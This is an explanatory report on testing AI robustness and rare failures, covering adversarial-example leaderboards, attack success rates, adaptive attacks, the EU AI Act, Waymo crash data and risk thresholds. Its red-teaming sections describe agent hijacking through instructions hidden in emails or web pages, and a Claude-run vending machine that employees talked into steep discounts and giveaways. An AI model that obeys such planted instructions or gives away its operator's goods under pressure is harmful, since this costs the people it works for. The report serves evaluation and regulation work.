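RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four automated attacks. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and allows attacks to change each colour value by at most 8 steps. The last column below includes results from attacks that researchers tailored to a particular model.

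| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Model from the 2017 paper | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| First place (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Second place (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| A defence from 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The undefended model gets 95 percent of the photographs right, but AutoAttack can make it misclassify every one of them.

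Accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it. The model in second place would rank first on AutoAttack's score alone. The 2020 defence lost more than half of its apparent robustness under a different attack. RobustBench therefore welcomes tailored tests alongside its own, but points out that nobody can standardise them because each one is specific to a defence.

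Testers can check whether an attack is weak by comparing it with others. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) runs a collection of attacks over a range of sizes of change to the input, and scores each attack by how close it comes to the lowest accuracy that any of them achieved. A poor score shows that an attack is inadequate, but even an attack with a perfect score may be weaker than one nobody has invented yet.

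A standard attack can also be too strong to be informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used milder attacks to compare ordinary image classifiers because AutoAttack pushed nearly all the undefended models below 10 percent accuracy. It also cites a criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect, which matters if a product screens its inputs.

RobustBench is now mostly a historical record, since its CIFAR-10 ranking has no entry newer than 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used RobustBench's 186 models to measure how much less accurate robust models are on unaltered images. Compared with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design, they scored an average of 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only,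 the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points. Bunzel also reports gaps of up to 29.5 points against the best ordinary models, but those models often had better designs, so that figure overstates the loss due to robustness itself.

A clinic would face this drawback with every patient, whether or not anyone ever attacked its detector. The drawback may be acceptable in some products and not in others. Tamponi and colleagues consider resistance to attack crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily relevant to a model that forecasts the spread of a virus.

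### Proofs within a radius

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no allowed change can alter an answer. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, defines a model's robustness at an input x as the size at which changes first start to alter its answer:

ρ(f, x) = inf{ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x, ε)-robust}

Here "(x, ε)-robust" means that no change of size up to ε alters the answer for x. For the linear model above, ρ is 0.5. For a neural network, a proof usually establishes only that ρ is at least some value, such as 0.3, so a photograph without a proof of robustness may still be robust.

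One RobustBench entry from 2020 has both a proof of robustness and an attack result. Its developers proved that it resists every allowed change on 32.24 percent of the 10,000 test photographs, and AutoAttack failed on 32.64 percent, so only 40 photographs remain unresolved. The top-ranked model has no such proof, and its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 73.71 percent. But the certified model classifies only 44.73 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, so few users would choose it.

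A proof covers only the changes in its stated set. If someone tilts the camera slightly, many colour values change by more than 8, and the proof no longer applies. A useful set is even harder to define for text, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that can reverse the right answer. Testers of language models and agents therefore mostly count how often attacks succeed.

### Attack success rates and the number of tries

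In red teaming, testers play the attacker and usually report an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is often the share of the attacker's goals that the testers achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. If the testers may try several times for each goal, the rate depends on how many tries they get. When each independent try has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, the same formula as for pass@k.

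| Tries per goal | 1% chance per try | 0.1% chance per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 392 | 98% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If a developer makes each attack attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs only about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which researchers reported a success rate of 89 percent for their own attack method and 31 percent for an older one. The researchers had scored the best of 392 responses per goal for their own method but a single response for the older one, so the figures do not show which method works better.

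The average success rate for single tries is not enough to calculate the rate for many tries, as with Agents A and B, which had the same average but very different pass@k scores. If each of 100 attacks has a 1 percent chance of success per try, about 63 of them will succeed at least once in 100 tries each. If one attack always works and the other 99 never do, the average is the same but only one will succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues found in an experiment that changing a model's settings barely affected the average for single tries, except at the extremes, but raised the rate for the best of 49 tries because more goals now had a small chance of success. Testers should therefore report the result for each goal and each try.

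The software that decides whether an attack worked can distort the rate too. If the true rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes it recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed 50 percent of the time against each of two systems, and the judging software is right 80 percent of the time on both. It reports a success rate of 46 percent for one system and 60 percent for the other because it makes different kinds of mistake on each. The problem gets worse when attacks rarely succeed. If the true rate is 1 percent, and the software recognises 90 percent of successes but wrongly counts 3 percent of failures as successes, it will report 3.9 percent. More than three quarters of the reported successes would be failed attacks.

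The goals may also be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined ten requests from a widely cited study, which had counted a response to any of them as a breach of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged one to be a clear breach, seven to be borderline and two to be allowed. A model that answered all ten would have had an attack success rate of 100 percent, even though most of its answers would not have been clear breaches.

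### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks becomes a poor test once developers have built a defence against that list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

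Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same pattern when they tested agents for hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when the testers used attacks they had developed for the new version. The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, also reported in January 2025 that repeating attacks raised their average success rate from 57 to 80 percent, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

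These results come from models that are now old, but newer ones are also vulnerable. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. The agents were built on 13 leading models, and Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* that attacks succeeded against every model. Some models may still have been hard to hijack. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 21,000, and even one that resisted 99.9 percent of them would have failed about 21 times. Gray Swan's success rates are per attempt, so they are not directly comparable with rates per goal.

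Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not what resources that would take. A real attacker hoping for a €40 refund may give up sooner. A shop can also limit the number of tries. If it sends a customer to a human after five suspicious requests, a fraudster with a 1 percent chance per try succeeds only about 5 percent of the time. But a fraudster with 20 accounts gets 100 tries, which raises the chance of success to about 63 percent. A low success rate on an adaptive test is therefore reassuring only if the tester had at least as many tries, and as much knowledge of the system, as a likely attacker.

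### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses and change what the systems do or how well they work. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What a tester could measure |
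|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampers with the training data | Performance after training on data with a stated share of altered examples |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with a ready-made component used in training | How often the provider's checks detect a tampered component |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Designs an input to cause a mistake | Robust accuracy or attack success rate |
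| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts protected information | How much of that information a tester can recover |

The paragraph also lists "model flaws", which are weaknesses and not attacks.

Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as dividing failures by cause. Paragraph 4, on robustness, covers unintended causes such as errors and faults, while paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers deliberate ones. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, calling the first non-adversarial and the second adversarial. A provider who gives a regulator a "robustness report" full of attack results has therefore supplied evidence for the cybersecurity duty, but possibly none for the Act's robustness duty.

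Nolte and colleagues point out that the division also conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, under which a cyber threat can be "any potential circumstance, event or action" that could harm a network or information system. That includes unintended events, such as a flood in a server room.

The two paragraphs also set different standards. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults, while paragraph 5 requires them simply to be "resilient" to attacks, which no system could fully achieve. As with paragraph 4, it makes more sense to read the duty as requiring an appropriate level of resilience, especially since paragraph 5 requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

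Nolte and colleagues also stress that the Act's duties apply to systems, whereas researchers usually test models. Limiting the number of attempts or requiring a human check before each large refund leaves the model's robust accuracy unchanged but makes the system harder to exploit. A provider whose model is easily fooled might therefore still comply if the rest of the system contained the damage. A good RobustBench score would not be enough for compliance if anyone could tamper with the training data.

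### The draft standard and the NIST taxonomy

CEN-CENELEC has drafted a standard, prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*), to support Article 15(5) of the Act. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. It covers adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria, and it states that its measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in the technical documentation. Following the draft does not yet give a provider a presumption of compliance with the Act.

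The draft defines an adversarial example as an input that differs slightly from a typical one. This fits the altered photographs on RobustBench, but a fraudster's message to a refund agent may look nothing like an ordinary request. The draft therefore has separate definitions for prompt injection, in which the attacker supplies instructions to an AI system. The attacker types the instructions in directly, or the system reads them in a document or web page, which is the indirect kind. The direct kind helps clarify whether a customer whom the shop has invited to chat can be an "unauthorised third party" under Article 15(5), since the drafters evidently think that someone with permission to use a system can still attack it.

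The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a broader, voluntary taxonomy of attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites the 2025 edition, NIST AI 100-2e2025. The taxonomy separates attacks on systems that classify or predict from attacks on systems that generate content. It then sorts them by the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs. It sets no pass mark, but if a test report included all these details and the number of tries, a reader could judge whether two success rates are comparable.

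### Who tests what

Because the Act separates robustness from cybersecurity, different people may run the two kinds of test. Staff who know how clinics photograph moles can test the detector on photos taken in dim rooms or with new cameras, while security specialists try to fool it. Punzi and colleagues make the same division in their checklist, where they ask providers for one numerical threshold for robustness and separate indicators and thresholds for cybersecurity.

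Neither team's results can replace the other's. A detector that withstands every change of up to 8 steps per colour value also withstands accidental changes of that size, but a new brand of camera may change the picture far more. Results from twenty real clinics reveal little about how the detector would perform against someone who searches for the worst case. The teams also have to talk to each other, because training against attacks can lower ordinary accuracy by several points and put the product below its accuracy threshold. The checklist rightly includes a question about whether cybersecurity measures affect the other requirements.

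The label can also determine which rules a provider follows. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77*, a high-risk system covered by the EU's cybersecurity regulation for digital products can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement by meeting that regulation's essential requirements. The provider still needs separate evidence of accuracy and robustness. Article 15(2) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but it covers cybersecurity only if that counts as one of the "other relevant performance metrics".

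Some failures are not clearly the responsibility of either team. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and a later version at the Wall Street Journal lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. A customer who asks for a discount is neither a hacker nor an accidental disturbance like bad lighting. Agents of this kind are often not high-risk, so Article 15 may not require anyone to test for such failures. A shop that wants to estimate its losses would have to include pushy customers in its ordinary test cases and let them try more than once.

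## Rare failures: how much testing is enough

A shop that tests its refund agent on 200 customers and finds 30 mistakes has measured an error rate of 15 percent. Testing it on another 200 customers would probably produce a slightly different rate, perhaps 12 or 17 percent, even if the agent had not changed. When mistakes are this common, the difference hardly matters. But a test on 200 customers may miss a rare and expensive mistake, such as a €4,000 refund for a television that was never returned.

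### Sampling error and confidence intervals

The standard error (SE) is the amount by which a result typically varies between samples of the same size. For a share p measured on n independent test cases, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For the refund agent, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured error rate, so here it runs from about 10 to 20 percent. If testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true error rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many customers.

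The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and in many tests they are not. Suppose the testers invented only 40 customers and wrote each one's request in five wordings. If the agent always treats the five wordings alike, the test contains 40 pieces of evidence and not 200, and the interval widens to between 4 and 26 percent. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_{i≠j} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

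Here s_ic is the score on question i in group c, and s̄ is the average score. The added sum is positive when scores in the same group tend to be high or low together.

Correcting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. In Miller's calculation with Anthropic models, the correction raised its standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which makes the test about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. MGSM's 2,500 mathematics questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages, and its standard error nearly doubled.

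Running the same questions again makes a test score more precise, but only up to a point. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of success is spread evenly across questions, from 0 to 100 percent. Two runs per question instead of one reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Unlimited runs would reduce it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

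The choice of test questions adds uncertainty only when a claim extends beyond those questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the institute's February 2026 guidance on statistics for AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider. When NIST's researchers tested 22 language models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A shop needs to know generalized accuracy, since next year's customers will ask questions that are not in the test. NIST also shows that a statistical model which estimates the difficulty of each question can narrow the interval, but this requires more assumptions about the data.

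### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent makes no expensive mistake with any of the 200 customers. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0 percent, which wrongly implies that the agent could never fail. An agent that makes such a mistake with one customer in 1,000 would still get through a test of 200 without one about 82 percent of the time (0.999²⁰⁰).

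The right calculation starts from the chance of a clean test. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would produce so clean a result less than 5 percent of the time. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

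p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. After 200 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1-in-10,000 claim from 30,000 to about 47,000, and a second raises it to about 63,000. Even an agent that fails once in 100,000 cases, which is ten times better than the claim requires, has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials.

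The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running 300 customers 100 times each does not give 30,000 independent trials, for the reason Miller gives. The rule also does not cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker's requests are not a random sample.

### Flight hours and road miles

Safety engineers often set targets far stricter than testing can demonstrate. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target used by the US Federal Aviation Administration of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about 820 years to log that many hours. Aircraft engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and their backups.

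Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, did the corresponding calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take the fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, because an estimate that precise requires nearly 100 deaths.

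The European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours. Showing that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. EU rules also slow the collection of this evidence. A special scheme has allowed driverless vehicles onto the market but limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would need about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift the registration limit, starting with cars that park themselves.

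### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, based on the sum of the figures it publishes for its five operating areas. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not prove that Waymo's cars cause no more deaths than human drivers do. The 275 million figure applies only to a record with no deaths and uses the national death rate, and Waymo's headline comparison combines fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury.

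Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected at the average human rate over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crash type | Waymo's reduction | Implied crashes, Waymo against humans | Approximate 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% (55 fewer) | 3 against 58 | 85% to 99% |
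| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% (357 fewer) | 78 against 435 | 78% to 86% |

The last two columns are calculated from Waymo's rounded figures and treat the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. The interval for serious injuries is wider because it is based on about three crashes, but even its lower end is a very large reduction.

Breaking the record down by type of crash gives more detail but leaves fewer crashes in each category. An earlier Waymo paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists, 82 percent fewer that injured motorcyclists, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo (2026) reports an 82 percent reduction in crashes with any reported injury over the 220 million miles to the end of March.

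Waymo has an interest in these results, but it publishes its mileage, crash and benchmark data, as its *Safety Impact Data Hub Release Notes* (2025) show, so outsiders can redo the calculation. The research has also been peer reviewed, according to Quartz (2026), and the company reports its crashes to federal authorities. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so it can't exclude crashes by blaming someone else.

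Quartz also reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, which is a more serious limitation. The comparison is still fair for those roads, since the human rate comes from the same areas, but it provides little evidence about snowy rural roads.

The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The average crash rate includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while reading their phones, and a careful driver would do better. If careful drivers had half as many crashes as the average, they would have had about 29 serious crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo had three, which is still about 90 percent fewer. The reduction in airbag crashes would shrink to 64 percent. Comparing Waymo with careful drivers therefore weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, unless careful drivers are several times safer than average.

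The total also combines miles driven with many versions of the software, and evidence about one version may not hold for the next. The reductions barely changed between Waymo's March and June figures. This is reassuring, but the total includes 220 million older miles, so a bad update would take a while to noticeably change the reductions.

### Simulated miles and hard cases

Waymo could collect this record only by putting its cars on the road. To judge a car beforehand, developers need tests that yield more evidence per mile than uneventful driving does. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describes several such tests in its guidance on the EU rules.

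A developer of self-driving taxis can estimate how often rare collisions will happen by simulating, for example, a million variations of a child stepping into the road, with different speeds, distances and light. To turn the results into a collision rate, the developer weights each situation by how often it happens. If the simulated car hits the child in one of every 1,000 cases, and a child steps out once per 100,000 miles, this situation contributes one collision per 100 million miles. If the taxis work near schools, where children step out five times as often, the contribution is five times as large. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) warns that the estimate is valid only if the scenarios are accurate and sufficiently complete and the simulator reproduces the sensors' weaknesses. Data on the most severe crashes are scarce, so the weights for these crashes, which matter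 most, are the least certain.

Developers can also replay recordings of entire real trips to a new version of the software, so they don't have to invent the traffic or guess how common each situation is. However, a recorded cyclist cannot react if the new software brakes earlier than the old version did, so the replay becomes less realistic as soon as the car behaves differently.

Concentrating tests on hard cases works for software of any kind. Suppose the refund agent makes expensive mistakes only when a customer has paid partly by gift card, which 1 percent of customers do. An overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then means a rate of 1 in 100 among those customers, so 300 tests on them without a failure can rule it out, instead of 30,000 tests on customers in general. But the testers have to know which cases cause failures, because the 300 tests provide no evidence about expensive mistakes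 with other customers. They also have to know how common the hard cases are. If 3 percent of customers pay partly by gift card, the limit that the same tests place on the overall failure rate is three times as high.

### Learning from near-failures

Engineers can learn more from a near miss, such as a car stopping 10 centimetres from a pedestrian, than from a thousand miles of driving on an empty road. The JRC suggests searching recorded trips for events in which the car came close to breaking a safety criterion, then simulating many variations of them. Engineers can also use near misses to estimate how often the car will hit someone. For example, if stops within a metre are ten times as common as stops within half a metre, they can extend that trend to a distance of zero. This assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't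 brake, so this kind of failure doesn't produce close stops.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied extrapolation to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model may refuse every dangerous request in a test of a few thousand requests and still comply with one after release, when it receives billions. But a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so testers can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is even if the model never gives it, and extrapolate from these probabilities as they would from near misses.

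The researchers found that as a set of requests grows, the highest probability that any one of them gets a harmful answer rises predictably. In a simplified example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million requests has a one-in-100 chance. The actual method fits a curve from extreme-value statistics, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood. Its forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the researchers had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

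With the same number of tests, this forecast provides far more information than the rule of three, but it assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the tested range and that people keep sending the same kinds of request. If someone posts a new way around the model's refusals and thousands of people copy it, the forecast no longer applies.

### Splitting a failure into parts

Engineers can also divide a rare failure into more common ones that all have to happen together. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its camera and its laser scanner both miss the person. If each sensor misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million. Testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure to establish that combined rate directly, but only about 30,000 per sensor to establish the individual rates.

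The calculation assumes that the camera and scanner fail independently. If 1 percent of the camera's misses happen in fog that also blinds the scanner, the car misses one pedestrian in a million, 100 times as many as if the failures were independent. The JRC accepts the method only where the system's design justifies assuming a degree of independence. That assumption is harder to justify for language models, because in experiments cited by Pan and colleagues, agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

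### The safety case

None of these methods is sufficient alone, so developers combine them in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The main claim might be that "this taxi presents no unreasonable risk on the streets of Phoenix". Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, should together establish the main one. For example, simulations might support the claim that the car stops for pedestrians, and a comparison with test-track runs might support the further claim that the simulator is realistic.

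A safety case requires a developer to write down assumptions that a single failure rate would hide, including the independence of the sensors and the weights in the simulation, so a reviewer can challenge each one. But a safety case depends on its author having thought of every important way the system could fail, and an argument with a missing branch can look as convincing as a complete one. It therefore needs a competent, independent reviewer. Consumer Reports (2026), the American product-testing organisation, warned the US road-safety regulator that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe.

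### What vehicle regulators accept as proof

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules on automated driving systems, in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China.

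Neither text binds manufacturers yet. According to a United Nations notice (2026), Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. The other text has legal force only where a country writes it into its own law. A country may decline by explaining its reasons in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

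Both texts require an automated car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the manufacturer must demonstrate this in a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system and must report on the cars' performance after launch. The rules assume that the software does not learn while driving, so the evidence stays valid between updates.

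The texts set no maximum crash rate. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The texts also do not specify how to measure a careful driver. In May the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain its own method (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). One manufacturer might calculate whether an attentive driver could have avoided a crash, while another might check that the car behaves as careful drivers do, for example by slowing down outside a school.

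Consumer Reports objects that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The rule of three partly explains the regulators' reluctance, because no manufacturer could supply road evidence before launch that its cars stay below a maximum death rate. Pass/fail tests can expose a bad car, but they cannot show that a car fails only once in a million encounters. For example, the EU's 2022 rules require a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at walking pace. Ten clean runs of that test would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

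But the arithmetic doesn't justify letting the manufacturer choose the target, because a regulator could set a maximum failure rate and accept simulation and a safety case as evidence that a system meets it. The EU rules include an indicative number but let the manufacturer define its own acceptance criteria. The European Transport Safety Council objected to this when the rules were in draft and argued that authorities should set acceptable safety levels.

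Different countries will have different reviewers for the argument. In the EU, an approval authority examines the manufacturer's documents and verifies them with spot checks and tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly investigates afterwards, so Consumer Reports wants any American version of the rules to require independent assessment. Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 will recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without another review of its safety case.

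## Acceptable risk: how regulators judge a measured failure

Suppose the skin-cancer detector and the refund agent each get 2 percent of their cases wrong. Most research papers would report only that error rate. A regulator, or a company that has to satisfy one, must also decide whether people may use the system, and that rate could be far too high for one product and acceptable for the other.

### From an error rate to a risk

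Under Article 3 of the AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard on the subject, uses the same two components. The probability of harm is not the error rate, because many errors are harmless and people correct others before they do damage:

Probability of harm per case = share of cases with a harmful error × share of those errors that nobody corrects in time

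Suppose a clinic uses the detector on 10,000 patients a year, 100 of whom have melanoma. The detector makes 200 errors, 10 of them missed melanomas and 190 unnecessary referrals. A dermatologist corrects every unnecessary referral, after an appointment and some worry for the patient. Of the 10 patients with a missed melanoma, 4 notice the mole changing and come back in time. The other 6 get a late diagnosis.

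The refund agent handles 50,000 requests a year and makes 1,000 errors. It underpays 600 customers by €20 each and overpays 400 by the same amount. Nine in ten of the underpaid customers complain and staff pay them the difference, so the other 60 lose €20 each. The overpaid customers don't report the errors, so the shop loses €8,000.

| | Detector | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per year | 10,000 | 50,000 |
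| Errors (2%) | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors that could seriously harm a patient or cost a customer money | 10 | 600 |
| Errors that nobody corrects in time | 6 | 60 |
| Probability of harm per case | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| Severity | Late cancer diagnosis, possibly fatal | Loss of €20 |

A customer is twice as likely to be harmed as a patient, but hardly anyone would call the refund agent the riskier product. The Act does not specify how to combine probability and severity. Multiplying them works only if both harms can be measured in the same unit, and people disagree about how many lost €20 refunds are as bad as one late cancer diagnosis. The comparison is easier when the harm is the same. If 100 clinics like this one buy the detector, about 600 patients a year will get a late diagnosis. Each patient's risk is still 0.06 percent, but a regulator has reason to care about the total too.

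The clinic's procedures can change the risk even if the detector's error rate stays at 2 percent. If a nurse rechecks every mole the detector does not refer and catches 5 of the 10 missed melanomas, the number of late diagnoses falls to about 3. If the clinic instead tells patients that "no referral" means they do not need to come back, all 10 may get a late diagnosis, more than three times as many.

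### Article 9, step by step

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. The provider starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. For the detector, these include missed melanomas, unnecessary biopsies and worse results on dark skin. The draft standard separates the source of a harm from the situation that exposes someone to it and from the harm itself, which shows the provider where it could intervene. For example, a shortage of training photographs of dark skin may lead the detector to clear a patient with melanoma, who may then start treatment months late.

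The provider then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as someone photographing a mole at home with a phone. Under the draft standard, foreseeable misuse can be intentional or accidental. An estimate made before launch is provisional, because the provider must add what it learns from monitoring the product once it is on sale.

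Next, the provider reduces the risks, following the order of priority in Article 9. The provider must first eliminate or reduce them through the system's design, as far as is technically feasible. It then adds protective measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give users information and, where appropriate, training. The developer of the detector could therefore collect more photographs of dark skin, make the software reject blurred pictures, and explain the remaining weaknesses in the instructions. It could not skip the first two steps and rely on a warning in the manual if better design was feasible.

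Article 9 requires providers to consider how their measures interact, because measures can conflict. For example, lowering the detector's cut-off score finds more melanomas but sends more healthy people to a dermatologist. The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A shortage of dermatologists may delay treatment as much as a missed melanoma does, but the detector's provider can do little about it.

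The provider must test the system before putting it on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance and suited to the intended purpose. Such a threshold might require 95 percent confidence that the detector finds at least 80 percent of melanomas. If the detector found 180 of 200 melanomas in the test, it would pass, because the confidence interval for recall would start at about 85 percent. If it found 18 of 20, recall would still be 90 percent, but the interval would start at about 70 percent and the detector would fail.

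Article 9 also requires providers to test earlier, to find the most suitable protective measures. According to the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, providers should also demonstrate through testing that these measures work. For the detector, that means measuring how many missed melanomas the nurse catches, because a nurse who sees "no referral" on the screen about 97 times out of 100 may stop looking carefully.

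Finally, the risk that remains must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The second condition matters because small risks add up. If a product has ten hazards, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of seriously harming a user, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,000. A provider could find the risk from each hazard acceptable and still have to reject the product because the overall risk is too high.

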